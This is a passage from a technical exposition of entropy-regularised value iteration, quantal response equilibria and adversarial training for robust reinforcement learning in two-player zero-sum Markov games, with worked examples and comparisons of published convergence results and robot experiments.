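| 3 | 7.408 | 6.275 | 6.983 | 5.866 |
| 4 | 7.596 | 6.517 | 7.017 | 6.000 |
| 5 | 7.686 | 6.628 | 7.023 | 6.024 |
| 10 | 7.772 | 6.733 | 7.0245 | 6.0296 |
| Limit | 7.775 | 6.736 | 7.0245 | 6.0296 |

In the first sweep, both routes have an estimated value of 0, so the value of 0.693 at S comes entirely from the entropy of a 50/50 choice between them, which is log 2.

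Convergence is slower at the higher temperature. Near the limit, each sweep multiplies the error at P by γ times the probability of staying there. In the exact game, this factor is 0.18. At τ = 1, the walker also stays when the learner waits, and the factor rises to 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.46) = 0.51.

Without the entropy bonus, the soft policy's return from S is 5.45 against the adversary's best reply. This is 0.58 below the exact min-max value of 6.03, and that gap is the policy's exploitability. The soft value at S is higher, at 6.736, because it includes 1.29 of entropy bonus.

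Waiting accounts for about 0.47 of this loss, because the soft walker spends an average of 2.3 steps at P, compared with 1.25 for a walker that always goes ahead when it can. The remaining 0.11 comes from the 15 per cent of choices that go to the ledge.

The entropy available at P also distorts the choice of route. At τ = 1, the probability of taking the long route is 0.26 without takeovers, 0.62 at p = 0.1 and 0.85 at p = 0.2. Softening makes the change gradual, as intended, but the two routes become equally likely at p ≈ 0.067, well below the exact switching point of 0.105. At p = 0.1, a designer who relied on the soft policy to identify the better route would choose the long one, although the short one is still slightly better.

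The reward for prolonging the walk depends on how the bonus is defined. With the relative-entropy penalty of Grau-Moya and colleagues and a uniform reference policy, the bonus on every step is lower by τ log 2. This change would not affect behaviour in an endless process, but the walk can end, and prolonging it no longer earns extra bonuses. At τ = 1, the learner goes ahead at P with probability 0.74 instead of 0.54, and its worst-case return from S rises from 5.45 to 5.62. This definition seems safer for tasks that end.

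### Other temperatures

The same calculation at p = 0.2 for several temperatures gives:

| τ | V(P) | Goes ahead at P | V(S) | Takes long route at S | Worst-case return from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.963 | 0.41 | 7.915 | 0.78 | 5.19 |
| 1 | 7.775 | 0.54 | 6.736 | 0.85 | 5.45 |
| 0.5 | 7.190 | 0.76 | 6.185 | 0.93 | 5.78 |
| 0.25 | 7.043 | 0.94 | 6.045 | 0.99 | 5.98 |
| 0.1 | 7.0245 | 0.999 | 6.030 | 1.00 | 6.03 |
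| Exact game | 7.0244 | 1 | 6.030 | 1 | 6.03 |

As the temperature rises, the soft value goes up and the worst-case return goes down. The soft value is the algorithm's output, so choosing the temperature with the highest output would select the policy with the lowest worst-case return in the table.

The adversary's behaviour also changes above τ ≈ 1.15, where V(P) exceeds 8 and waiting is therefore worth more than 7.2, the value of going ahead. The learner then waits more often than not, and the adversary uses its turns to push the walker forward, because ending the walk cuts off the entropy bonus. This is the adversary's best reply in the soft game, but a different reply would reduce the ordinary return more. At τ = 2, the learner's ordinary return from S is 5.54 against the adversary that the algorithm produces, but 5.19 against one that wastes time at P. Testing a soft learner only against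 its own soft adversary can therefore overstate its robustness.

### Bounding the error

Entropy is never negative, and over an endless discounted process the bonuses add up to at most τ log |A|/(1 − γ). For every pair of policies, the soft return therefore lies between the ordinary return and the ordinary return plus this amount. Taking the minimum over ν and then the maximum over π preserves both inequalities, so

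V\*(s) ≤ V_τ(s) ≤ V\*(s) + τ log |A|/(1 − γ).

A similar argument covers the learner's policy. Let J(π) be the worst-case return of π from s, let J_τ(π) be its worst-case soft return, and let π_τ be the soft learner's policy. Then

J(π\*) ≤ J_τ(π\*) ≤ J_τ(π_τ) ≤ J(π_τ) + τ log |A|/(1 − γ).

The middle inequality holds because π_τ maximises J_τ, so the soft learner's exploitability is also at most τ log |A|/(1 − γ). Only the learner's entropy enters the bound, because the adversary has no entropy bonus.

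For the walker at τ = 1, the bound is 0.693/0.1 = 6.93. The actual value error is 0.75 at P and 0.71 at S, and the exploitability at S is 0.58. The bound is loose because it allows for a learner that chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step forever. The walker makes only a few decisions, and at the ledge it has almost no freedom to randomise.

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give a sharper estimate for a single decision-maker with a penalty on relative entropy: the loss in ordinary return is at most τ times the discounted relative entropy that an optimal policy would accumulate. The estimate applies directly to the version of the walk with this penalty if the adversary's policy is held fixed. An optimal walker makes about two decisions in discounted terms, and each adds log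 2 to the relative entropy, so the bound at τ = 1 is 1.43, compared with an actual loss of 0.41.

Even this bound shrinks only in proportion to τ, while the exploitability in the table falls much faster, from 0.25 at τ = 0.5 to 0.05 at τ = 0.25 and 0.0006 at τ = 0.1. Müller and Cayci explain this pattern too. They prove that the error of entropy regularisation in a decision process shrinks like exp(−Δ/τ), up to a polynomial factor, where Δ > 0 depends on the problem, and they prove a lower bound with the same exponential rate.

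The reason can be seen at P, where going ahead in the exact game gives the learner a payoff 0.70 higher than waiting. Under a softmax with that gap, the odds of waiting are exp(−0.70/τ), which is 0.5 at τ = 1 but only 0.0009 at τ = 0.1. Once the temperature is well below the gap, further reductions remove nearly all the remaining mistakes. When two actions are almost equally good, the odds of a mistake begin to fall exponentially only at very low temperatures, but choosing the wrong action also lowers the payoff only slightly.

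### Choosing the temperature and stopping

The general bound guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.1 if the temperature is at most 0.1 × (1 − γ)/log |A|, which is 0.014 for the walker. This is very cautious, since the table shows that 0.25 is already low enough. With γ = 0.99, the bound would require a temperature ten times lower. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) relates the error to the regularisation weight for games in which both players have entropy bonuses, so the same trade-off exists there.

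It is more useful to solve the game at several decreasing temperatures, starting each run from the values of the previous one. Fixing the learner's policy after each run and solving the adversary's ordinary decision process without entropy bonuses gives the worst-case return, which is the quantity that matters for robustness. Once this return stops improving, lowering the temperature further has little benefit. For the walker, the return stops improving at a temperature between 0.25 and 0.1.

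Whether τ is large or small depends on the payoff gap between actions. In the two-route problem, a temperature of 1 is larger than the gap of 0.70 at P, so the walker dawdles, even though rewards range from −10 to 10.

There is little reason to go much lower than necessary. At a very low temperature, a small change in p can flip the learner's policy almost as abruptly as in the exact game, so the smoothness is gone. The exponentials can also exceed the range of ordinary computer arithmetic, which overflows above about exp(709). Subtracting the largest entry M(s) = max_a m(s, a) avoids this:

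V(s) = M(s) + τ log Σ_a exp( (m(s, a) − M(s))/τ ).

Every exponent is now 0 or negative, and the result is unchanged.

The stopping rule in the algorithm comes from the contraction. If V′ = T_τ V is the result of a sweep, then

‖V′ − V_τ‖ ≤ γ ‖V − V_τ‖ ≤ γ ‖V − V′‖ + γ ‖V′ − V_τ‖,

and rearranging gives

‖V′ − V_τ‖ ≤ γ ‖V′ − V‖/(1 − γ).

The last change therefore limits the remaining error, which is at most nine times as large when γ = 0.9. For the walker at τ = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the rule stops after 12 sweeps, when the actual error is below 0.001. Relying on the factor γ^k alone would require 64 sweeps.

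This tolerance applies to V_τ, which differs from the min-max value because of the entropy bonus. At τ = 1, the soft value at P overestimates the min-max value by 0.75, so reducing the iteration error from 0.01 to 0.0001 would barely improve the estimate.

At low temperatures, the learner's policy needs a tighter tolerance than the values do. An error of ε in V can change each m(s, a) by up to γε, and therefore the log-odds between two actions by up to 2γε/τ. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.018 at τ = 1 but 1.8 at τ = 0.01, which is enough to multiply the odds by about six. The tolerance should therefore be a small fraction of τ.

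## How close the soft solution is to an equilibrium

Soft value iteration has a closed form for takeovers because their stage games are separable. The gust game isn't separable, so its soft solution has to balance two random policies against each other.

### Two softmaxes that answer each other

Suppose the adversary also receives an entropy bonus. In a matrix game with payoffs M(a, b), the players now compete over

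f(π, ν) = Σ_a,b π(a) M(a, b) ν(b) + τ H(π) − τ H(ν).

The learner maximises f and the adversary minimises it, so the minus sign rewards the adversary for its own randomness. With the other player's policy fixed, each player's best reply is a softmax. At a saddle point both conditions hold at once:

π(a) ∝ exp( Σ_b M(a, b) ν(b) / τ )

ν(b) ∝ exp( −Σ_a π(a) M(a, b) / τ )

Here ∝ means that the probabilities are the right-hand sides divided by their sum. A pair that satisfies both conditions is a quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 to describe players with imperfect knowledge of the payoffs. Each player sees every action's expected payoff plus a random error, and picks the action that looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution with scale τ, the choice probabilities are a softmax at temperature τ. The same equations therefore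 describe both players who like randomness and players who misjudge their payoffs.

In the gust game, let x be the probability that the drone flies low and y the probability that the gust comes high. Flying low pays 3y on average and flying high pays 2 − y, while a high gust holds the drone to 1 + 2x and a low gust to 2 − 2x. The two softmaxes are

x = 1/(1 + exp((2 − 4y)/τ)) and y = 1/(1 + exp((4x − 1)/τ)).

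At τ = 1 the solution is x = 0.378 and y = 0.375. The drone's worst case is a low gust, which gives it a return of 1.245. At τ = 0.1 the solution is x = 0.253 and y = 0.473, with a worst-case return of 1.495. The exact equilibrium has x = 1/4, y = 1/2 and a value of 1.5.

A solution always exists. Replacing each policy with the softmax reply to the other is a continuous map from pairs of policies to pairs of policies, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The solution is also unique. Suppose (π, ν) and (π′, ν′) were both equilibria. In a zero-sum game, combining one player's policy from one equilibrium with the other player's policy from another gives a third, so (π, ν′) would also be an equilibrium. Then π and π′ would both be best soft replies to ν′. Entropy is strictly concave, so the best soft reply is unique and π = π′. The same argument gives ν = ν′.

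In a Markov game, the regularised stage game replaces the ordinary one in every state. The proof for Shapley's iteration still works, because the entropy terms don't depend on the guess V and cancel when we compare two guesses. Repeated sweeps therefore converge to a unique soft value, and the error shrinks by a factor of γ per sweep. However, each sweep now requires solving a pair of coupled softmax equations in every state, and these generally have no closed-form solution.

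### The two-sided bound

Let G(s; π, ν) be the ordinary return V(s; π, ν) plus τ times the learner's discounted entropy, minus τ times the adversary's. As before, the learner's discounted entropy lies between 0 and log |A|/(1 − γ), and the adversary's between 0 and log |B|/(1 − γ).

Now let (π_τ, ν_τ) be the quantal response equilibrium, and let π′ and ν′ be any other policies. Removing the entropy terms costs at most one player's bonus on each side:

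V(s; π′, ν_τ) ≤ G(s; π′, ν_τ) + τ log |B|/(1 − γ)

V(s; π_τ, ν′) ≥ G(s; π_τ, ν′) − τ log |A|/(1 − γ)

Since (π_τ, ν_τ) is a saddle point of G, G(s; π′, ν_τ) is at most G(s; π_τ, ν′). Subtracting the second line from the first gives

V(s; π′, ν_τ) − V(s; π_τ, ν′) ≤ τ (log |A| + log |B|)/(1 − γ).

If π′ and ν′ are the best replies, the left side is the duality gap, which is the learner's exploitability plus the adversary's corresponding shortfall. Neither term is negative, so the bound also applies to each one separately. Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022) use the same decomposition in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* to choose a temperature for a given accuracy.

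When each player has two actions and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.1 requires a temperature of 0.0072, half of what the one-sided bound required. In a single round of the gust game, the duality gap is again well below the bound. At τ = 1 the bound is 1.386 and the gap is 0.380, of which the learner accounts for 0.255. At τ = 0.1 the bound is 0.139 and the gap is 0.032.

(*Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* prints a bound on the change in equilibrium value without the factor 1/(1 − γ). The factor is necessary. With no rewards, two actions for the learner and one for the adversary, the soft value is τ log 2/(1 − γ), while the printed bound allows only τ log 2.)

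For the walker, the error fell exponentially once the temperature was below the payoff gap between a good action and a bad one. A mixed equilibrium has no such gap, because each player is indifferent between the actions it uses. The softmax makes flying high three times as likely as flying low only if its payoff is τ log 3 higher, so the adversary has to create that difference by favouring the low gust. At low temperatures, its probability of a high gust is therefore about 0.27τ too small, and its exploitability is proportional to τ. The learner's exploitability falls faster here, as about 0.55τ², because the adversary's equilibrium policy is an even mixture, which a softmax produces when the two payoffs are equal.

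Softening the adversary moves the learner away from its equilibrium policy. If only the learner receives an entropy bonus and both players still move at once, the adversary mixes only when both gusts hurt the drone equally, which requires x = 1/4. The drone therefore plays its exact equilibrium policy at every temperature up to about 1.8, whereas softening both players gives x = 0.378 at τ = 1. The reason to soften both is that simple update rules then have guaranteed rates of convergence.

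### Two-player soft Q-learning

Grau-Moya and colleagues give each player its own inverse temperature, β_pl for the learner and β_op for the opponent. A large positive β_op makes the opponent a capable partner, a large negative β_op makes it a capable adversary, and at zero the opponent follows its reference policy. Varying β_op covers the range from team games to zero-sum games.

They tested this on a five-by-six grid where the learner earned 1 for picking up an object and lost 0.02 per move, while the opponent could block its way. The learner's reward was low against strongly adversarial opponents and rose as β_op increased. In a version of Pong, a neural network mapped 13 numbers describing the game to 81 action values, one for each pair of moves. With β_pl = 20, the learner lost on balance to an opponent at β_op = −50 and did well against weak or cooperative ones.

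The learner can also use maximum likelihood to estimate β_op from the opponent's moves. On the grid, the estimates approached the true values of −10 and 5 from three different starting guesses. In Pong, setting β_pl to the opponent's estimated strength produced roughly even games.

To update the values, the algorithm uses one log-sum-exp inside another. Write τ_L = 1/β_pl for the learner's temperature and τ_A = −1/β_op for an adversary's, with reference policies ρ_L and ρ_A. Then

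m(s, a) = −τ_A log Σ_b ρ_A(b) exp( −Q(s, a, b)/τ_A )

V(s) = τ_L log Σ_a ρ_L(a) exp( m(s, a)/τ_L )

The learner's policy is proportional to ρ_L(a) exp(m(s, a)/τ_L). For the adversary's policy, the calculation takes the log-sum-exp over the learner's actions first.

Matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1 provides a quick test. Take uniform reference policies and a temperature of 1 for both players. If both choose evenly, the average payoff is 0 and neither pays a relative-entropy penalty. By symmetry this is the equilibrium, so the regularised value is 0. The nested formula gives

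m(heads) = m(tails) = −log( (e + e⁻¹)/2 ) = −0.434,

and hence a value of −0.434. Reversing the order of the two log-sum-exps gives +0.434. As the temperatures fall to 0, the two results tend to −1 and 1, the payoffs when one player must commit to a side of the coin and the other sees it.

Yet Grau-Moya and colleagues prove a lemma that the order of optimisation doesn't matter. The lemma is correct. With an adversary, the regularised payoff is concave in the learner's policy and convex in the adversary's, so its max-min equals its min-max. The discrepancy enters when their derivation moves the adversary's optimisation inside the average over the learner's actions. Against a learner policy π, an adversary that moves at the same time can achieve

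−τ_A log Σ_b ρ_A(b) exp( −Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a, b)/τ_A ).

Here the average over a is inside the exponential. The nested formula moves it outside, which lets the adversary reply to each action separately, as with the ordinary minimum in soft value iteration, and can only lower the value. Reversing the nesting order gives the learner the advantage and can only raise the value. The simultaneous value therefore lies between the two nested values, and all three are equal in separable games.

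The nested update still converges, but to the soft value of a game in which one side sees the other's action. In matching pennies this changes only the value, because the policies remain even by symmetry. In the gust game it changes the policy too:

| τ | Flies low, equilibrium | Worst-case return | Flies low, nested | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.451 | 1.099 | 0.443 | 1.113 |
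| 1 | 0.378 | 1.245 | 0.324 | 1.352 |
| 0.5 | 0.303 | 1.394 | 0.133 | 1.266 |
| 0.25 | 0.266 | 1.468 | 0.018 | 1.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.253 | 1.495 | 0.00005 | 1.000 |
| Limit as τ → 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

At high temperatures the nested policy has the better guarantee, and near τ = 0.76 it equals the exact equilibrium policy because two errors happen to cancel. One error moves the drone's policy towards an even mixture, and the other moves it towards always flying high. At lower temperatures only the second error remains, so lowering the temperature further makes the drone easier to exploit, even though it should bring the policy closer to equilibrium.

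A test against the algorithm's own adversary would not reveal the problem. In the limit, the adversary from the nested calculation always sends the low gust, and a drone that always flies high earns 2 against it, even though that drone is guaranteed only 1.

The soft solution's distance from an equilibrium matters little for a video-game opponent of adjustable strength, but it matters for a designer who treats the output as a robust policy.

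### Re-centring on equilibrium policies

Guan and colleagues point out that two-player soft Q-learning doesn't in general reach an equilibrium because its regularisation is fixed. With uniform reference policies, lowering the temperature wouldn't be enough, as the gust game shows. Guan and colleagues' method, SNQ2, changes the reference policies as well as the temperature.

SNQ2 keeps two tables of action values, one ordinary and one soft. Periodically, it solves the linear programs for the ordinary table and uses the equilibrium policies as the new reference policies. In between, it computes soft policies with the nested formulas and uses these policies to update the ordinary table.

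Meanwhile β falls towards 0, so the temperature rises and the soft policy approaches its reference, which here is the current estimate of the equilibrium. If the reference were uniform, the policy would become uniform instead. Guan and colleagues found that reducing β from 20 to 0.1 over about ten updates, multiplying it by about 0.59 each time, worked well.

The gust game shows why lowering β helps. With the exact equilibrium policies as references, the nested formula still makes the drone fly high almost every time at β = 20. At β = 0.1, the drone flies low with probability 0.248, which guarantees 1.496. As β tends to 0, the two log-sum-exps become ordinary averages over the reference policies, and their order makes no difference.

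The schedule adapts during training. If a new equilibrium policy performs much like the previous one, the algorithm waits longer before solving the next linear programs and relies more on its reference policies. It can also start from policies learned in an earlier environment. Guan and colleagues prove convergence to an equilibrium under regularity assumptions, and report a major speed-up over existing algorithms in several games. The simplest version in their proof solves the linear programs at every iteration, so any saving comes from the version that solves them periodically.

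### Computing the fixed point

In the gust game at τ = 1, repeatedly substituting the two softmax equations into each other converges to a solution, but slowly, because each round multiplies a small error by about 0.88. At τ = 0.1 the factor is about 75, and the policies cycle instead of converging. The drone flies low, the gust comes low, the drone flies high, the gust comes high, and the sequence repeats.

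Smaller steps prevent this. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* starts from an update that keeps part of the old policy:

π_t+1(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−ητ) exp( η Σ_b M(a, b) ν(b) )

ν_t+1(b) ∝ ν_t(b)^(1−ητ) exp( −η Σ_a π(a) M(a, b) )

Here η is the learning rate. At η = 1/τ the old policy drops out, leaving the plain softmax reply. The right-hand side still requires a choice of π and ν. Using the next policies, π_t+1 and ν_t+1, would make convergence very reliable, but they haven't been computed yet. An extragradient method therefore predicts them with a trial update against the opponent's current policy. It then returns to the starting point and makes the real update against the opponent's trial policy.

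The distance to the soft solution is defined here as the relative entropy of its policies with respect to the current ones, summed over the two players. If η is at most 1/(τ + 2K), where K is the largest absolute payoff, then after t rounds this distance is at most (1 − ητ)^t times its initial value. In the gust game, K = 3. If both players start from even mixtures, the theorem guarantees a distance below one millionth after 72 rounds at τ = 1 and after 713 rounds at τ = 0.1. The soft solution is nearer the true equilibrium at the smaller τ, but the bound requires about ten times as many rounds.

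A second variant, optimistic multiplicative weights, predicts using the previous round's trial policy. It evaluates the payoffs once per round instead of twice, but the theorem permits only about half the learning rate. Sokota and colleagues showed in 2022 that regularised updates can converge at a linear rate without a prediction step, though with a stricter limit on the step size.

The guarantee applies to the last round's policies. Many older results cover only the average over all rounds, which is awkward when policies are neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their policies. The proof also doesn't require the original game to have a unique equilibrium. To approximate an equilibrium of that game within ε, the designer sets τ proportional to ε, and the number of rounds grows as K/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

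The players may have different temperatures, in which case the larger one limits the learning rate and the smaller one determines the guaranteed speed. If only the learner is softened, the adversary's temperature is 0 and the guaranteed factor is 1, so the theorem does not guarantee any progress.

A real disturbance won't follow the update rule, so the case where only one player follows it also matters. If that player uses the optimistic variant with a learning rate that decreases over time, its regret in the regularised game grows only like log T over T rounds, whatever moves the opponent makes. Regret is the difference between the player's total score and that of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

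### From matrix games to Markov games

The same method solves the stage games inside value iteration. An outer loop updates Q(s, a, b) from the current values, and an inner loop runs the extragradient updates in each state, starting from uniform policies. (The paper reverses the signs of the entropy terms when it restates the stage game for this purpose. Its main definition has them right.)

With rewards between 0 and 1, the total number of inner rounds needed to approximate an equilibrium of the original game within ε grows like 1/((1 − γ)³ε), up to logarithmic factors. The total hardly depends on the number of states or actions, but each round takes more computation in a larger game because it updates every state, and each update involves all the actions there.

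Cen and colleagues remove the inner loop. At each step, their algorithm makes one optimistic update of both policies in every state and then moves the values part of the way towards the new estimate:

V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [ Σ_a,b π(a | s) Q(s, a, b) ν(b | s) + τ H(π(· | s)) − τ H(ν(· | s)) ]

with α = ητ. Since τ is below 1, the values change more slowly than the policies, which keeps the stage games nearly still while the players adapt to them.

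This is easier to program, but the proved convergence rate is worse. The theorem requires the learning rate η to be at most (1 − γ)³/(32,000 |S|), where |S| is the number of states. For a game with three states, two actions for each player and γ = 0.9, that is about 10⁻⁸, and at τ = 0.5 the error bound takes more than five billion steps to halve. The theorem proves that the method converges, but the learning rate it requires is too small to use in practice. Cen and colleagues note that the dependence on |S| reflects the worst case. For games with a fixed number of steps H, they allow a learning rate of 1/(8H), regardless of the number of states.

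Another practical limitation of their method is that each player has to tell the other the entropy of its current policy, since both entropies enter the value update. A designer who simulates both players can easily arrange this, but two independent learners could not.

Gradient descent-ascent is closer to the way people train neural networks. In *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent*, each player has a table of numbers, θ(s, a) for the learner and ψ(s, b) for the adversary, and a softmax of the table gives its policy. The players take turns:

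θ ← θ + α ∇_θ G and then ψ ← ψ − β ∇_ψ G,

where α and β are now the learning rates and G is the regularised return, averaged over the starting states. At a fixed temperature, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step if the initial policies are good enough relative to τ. If τ falls like k^(−1/3) over the steps k, the last policies approach an equilibrium of the original game with an error of order k^(−1/3). Making the error ten times smaller then takes a thousand times as many steps.

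The proof assumes that every state can be a starting state. It also assumes that, for some constant c > 0, every action has probability at least c in the regularised equilibrium at every temperature. The gust game satisfies this with c = 1/4. The two-route problem doesn't, because the probability of stepping aside at the ledge tends to 0 with the temperature. The assumption also fails in any takeover game in which one action is strictly worse than another, so the theorem doesn't cover most of the games for which soft value iteration works best.

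The theorem also requires the learner to change its policy much more slowly than the adversary. Tessler and colleagues' neural networks worked better with the opposite ratio.

| Method | Steps to come within ε of an equilibrium | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods* | 1/((1 − γ)³ε) | an inner loop for the stage games |
| Cen and colleagues | \|S\|/((1 − γ)⁵ε) | a very small learning rate |
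| *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent* | 1/ε³, times constants that depend on the game | every action keeps a minimum probability |

These rates omit logarithmic factors and date from 2021 and 2022. All three are for players that can compute exact expected payoffs or gradients, so they don't include the experience a learner would need to estimate them.

Small experiments suggest that the assumption about minimum probabilities is stronger than necessary. In a game with two states and two actions per player, where the equilibrium is mixed, regularised descent-ascent oscillated at first, then converged smoothly after about 10,000 steps. Without regularisation, the policies themselves never converged, although their average slowly did. In another game, whose deterministic equilibrium violates the assumption, the regularised method still converged. The unregularised method also converged, without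 oscillating, because each player's gradient always pointed towards the same action whatever the other player did.

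## Training the two players with neural networks

Shapley's iteration solves one matrix game per state, which is easy for a walker with three states, but a simulated robot has far too many. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner in Pinto and colleagues' experiments, has six motors and a state described by 17 numbers, and its adversary controls six force components. If each state number, motor command and force component could take only ten values, a table would need 10¹⁷ states, and each state's matrix game would have a million rows and a million columns.

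A neural network replaces the table with a formula. An actor network takes the state as input and outputs an action or a probability distribution over actions. A critic network estimates the future return. The actor for the half-cheetah has about 5,700 adjustable weights, which determine its behaviour in every state, including states that did not appear in training. This saves a great deal of memory, but changing the weights to improve the action in one state also changes the actions in others.

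### Alternating training

Pinto and colleagues' method, usually abbreviated to RARL, doesn't solve any matrix games. It works as follows:

1. Give both players' networks random weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the simulator with both players acting, record the states, actions and rewards, and use the record to improve the learner. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
3. Freeze the learner. Collect new runs and improve the adversary in the same way, with −r as its reward.
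4. Go back to step 2, for a few hundred rounds in all.

While one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. Pinto and colleagues use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which makes actions more likely if they led to better returns than expected and limits how far each update can change the policy.

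They compared RARL with plain TRPO on five simulated robots, training 50 policies per task from different random starts. The best policies earned these returns when nothing disturbed them:

| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
| Walker | 5418 | 5854 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |

RARL's best policy scored 7 to 8 per cent higher than the baseline's on two tasks and about 1 per cent lower on two others. When scores were averaged over all 50 policies, RARL did better than the baseline on all four of the harder tasks.

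In their main tests, Pinto and colleagues took the trained policies and varied the mass of the robot's torso (or of the pole, for the pendulum), the friction with the ground, and, for the hopper and the half-cheetah, both together. As these values moved away from those used in training, the returns of the TRPO policies fell sharply, while those of the RARL policies fell less. The researchers also froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies again did better, though they had trained against adversaries of the same kind.

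One adversary learned to push an upright pole in the cart's direction of travel when the cart was moving fast, so that the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have slowed down.

These results made adversarial training popular for robots, but the only baseline was a learner trained without disturbances, so the comparison can't show whether the robot needed an intelligent opponent or would have learned as much from random pushes.

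### From policy iteration to deep networks

Tessler and colleagues started from their policy iteration for takeovers, which has a convergence proof. Its convergence factor is 1 − η + γη. Each round changes a share η of the adversary's policy, which multiplies that share of the error by γ and leaves the remaining 1 − η of the error unchanged.

The deep version extends DDPG, an algorithm that trains a deterministic actor using a critic. It has three networks: the learner, the adversary and a shared critic Q(s, u), where u is the action the environment executes. Training updates the learner's parameters to raise Q and the adversary's to lower it. When the adversary takes over with probability p, the learner's gradient is scaled by 1 − p and the adversary's by p. Because the executed action is the only action the critic takes as input, that input is no larger than in ordinary DDPG.

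Exact best replies cannot be computed with neural networks, so the learner takes several gradient steps for each adversary step. Tessler and colleagues tuned the method on the hopper, with five random starts per setting, and tested it on body masses that did not appear in training. Takeover training worked best with p between 0.1 and 0.15, and they chose p = 0.1 with ten learner steps per adversary step. Blending often gave competitive results, but small changes in the settings could change its performance radically.

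With these settings fixed, both methods earned more reward than plain DDPG on most of the other robots, with and without perturbation. The theory does not predict the gain without perturbation. No policy can earn more in the unperturbed environment than the optimal policy for that environment, so the gain means that plain DDPG had stopped well short of the optimum. Adversarial training must have helped the learner find a better policy, apart from any effect on robustness.

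The adversary may help partly by making the learner explore more. Takeover training beat the baseline even without the random noise that DDPG normally adds to its actions, so the adversary's interventions seem to have provided enough exploration. Tessler and colleagues also trained learners with the robust updates but on data collected without the adversary's interference. Most of the improvement remained with blending, but none did with takeover, so takeover training needed both the robust updates and the interference.

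On the inverted pendulum, takeover training did worse than plain DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on a hopper may not suit a pendulum, or that an adversary that acts on a tenth of the turns is too strong when the task is to keep a pole from falling.

### Sampling policies with Langevin dynamics

Kamalaruban and colleagues traced some of the trouble to gradient training itself. They give an example in which each player controls one number and the learner's payoff is

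f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω.

The equilibrium is θ = ω = 0, with a payoff of 0. But both gradients are also zero wherever θω = 0.5, where the payoff is −0.25. If both players start at 1 and follow their gradients in small steps, θ rises to 1.37, ω falls to 0.37 and both stop. The learner could then raise its payoff to 1.27 by jumping to θ = −2, but it doesn't move because its gradient is zero. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the players get stuck like this from every starting point with θω > 0.5, and that extragradient methods also get stuck when their steps are small.

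Their remedy is to search for a probability distribution over networks instead of a single pair. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics does this by adding random noise to each gradient step:

θ ← θ + η ∇_θ J + √(2η) ε ξ,

where J is the learner's return, η the step size, ε the noise level and ξ a draw from a standard normal distribution. The adversary makes the same kind of step downhill. Against a fixed opponent, and with small steps, the learner's weights eventually follow a distribution proportional to exp(J/ε²). This is a softmax over entire networks with temperature ε². The noise can carry the players away from points where the gradient vanishes.

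The proof supporting this method is much weaker than the proof against its rivals. It shows that the average of θω falls slightly over two steps from a point where θω = 0.5, but not that the players reach equilibrium. The practical algorithm also returns a single set of weights for each player, a running average of recent samples, so the learner never plays the mixture the theory describes.

In the experiments, the two players controlled eight simulated robots by blending their actions, with δ = 0.1. When the robots' masses and frictions differed from those used in training, the Langevin version of DDPG generally did better than ordinary gradient training and an extragradient version. It also succeeded on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues' method had failed. However, for each robot, Kamalaruban and colleagues chose the best of 24 noise settings for their method and the best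 of six for the baselines. Because each setting had only five runs, the wider search alone could explain some of the advantage.

A single learner trained with Langevin noise and no adversary performed about as well as the two-player version and took much less computation to train, so the noise may matter more to performance than the two-player game.

### How training goes wrong

The simplest failure is cycling. In the gust game, if each player trains to a best reply while the other is frozen, the two follow the same cycle as softmax players at a low temperature. Wherever training stops, the drone has a deterministic policy that guarantees 0 or 1 instead of 1.5. Neural networks change more gradually, but the alternating scheme does not prevent them from cycling. Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar showed in 2020 that RARL can become unstable even when the dynamics are linear and the costs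 quadratic, a case that control engineers can solve exactly.

Old experience also becomes misleading as the adversary changes. Off-policy algorithms such as DDPG train the critic on stored transitions, many of which were collected against earlier versions of the adversary. The critic then estimates the return against a mixture of past adversaries.

The adversary may be too strong to learn against. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots a random sample of the states a simulated walker passed through during RARL training. In many of them, the walker had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed, so it spent much of its training on the ground.

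An adversary can also be too weak for the learner to learn anything from it. The walker in the two-route problem keeps to the ledge for every takeover probability below 0.105, so training it at p = 0.1 leaves its choice of route unchanged. A network adversary can also be weak because it has had too little training to find the attacks the rules allow. The learner's score in training then overstates its worst-case return.

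Even a strong adversary attacks in only one way, so the learner can overfit to it. In 2020, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues proposed training the learner against a population of adversaries, with one chosen at random as the opponent in each run. This makes it harder for the learner to specialise against a single adversary, but it multiplies the computation needed for training.

### Why the guarantees do not carry over

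The convergence proofs for tables rely on exact sweeps. Suppose instead that each sweep adds an error of at most ε in every state. The distance to the true value then satisfies

‖V_{k+1} − V\*‖ ≤ γ ‖V_k − V\*‖ + ε,

so it settles at or below ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 per sweep can grow to 100. That is still a guarantee, but it requires a bound on the error in the worst state. Network training reduces the average error over the states in its data, which may not include the states an adversary would seek out.

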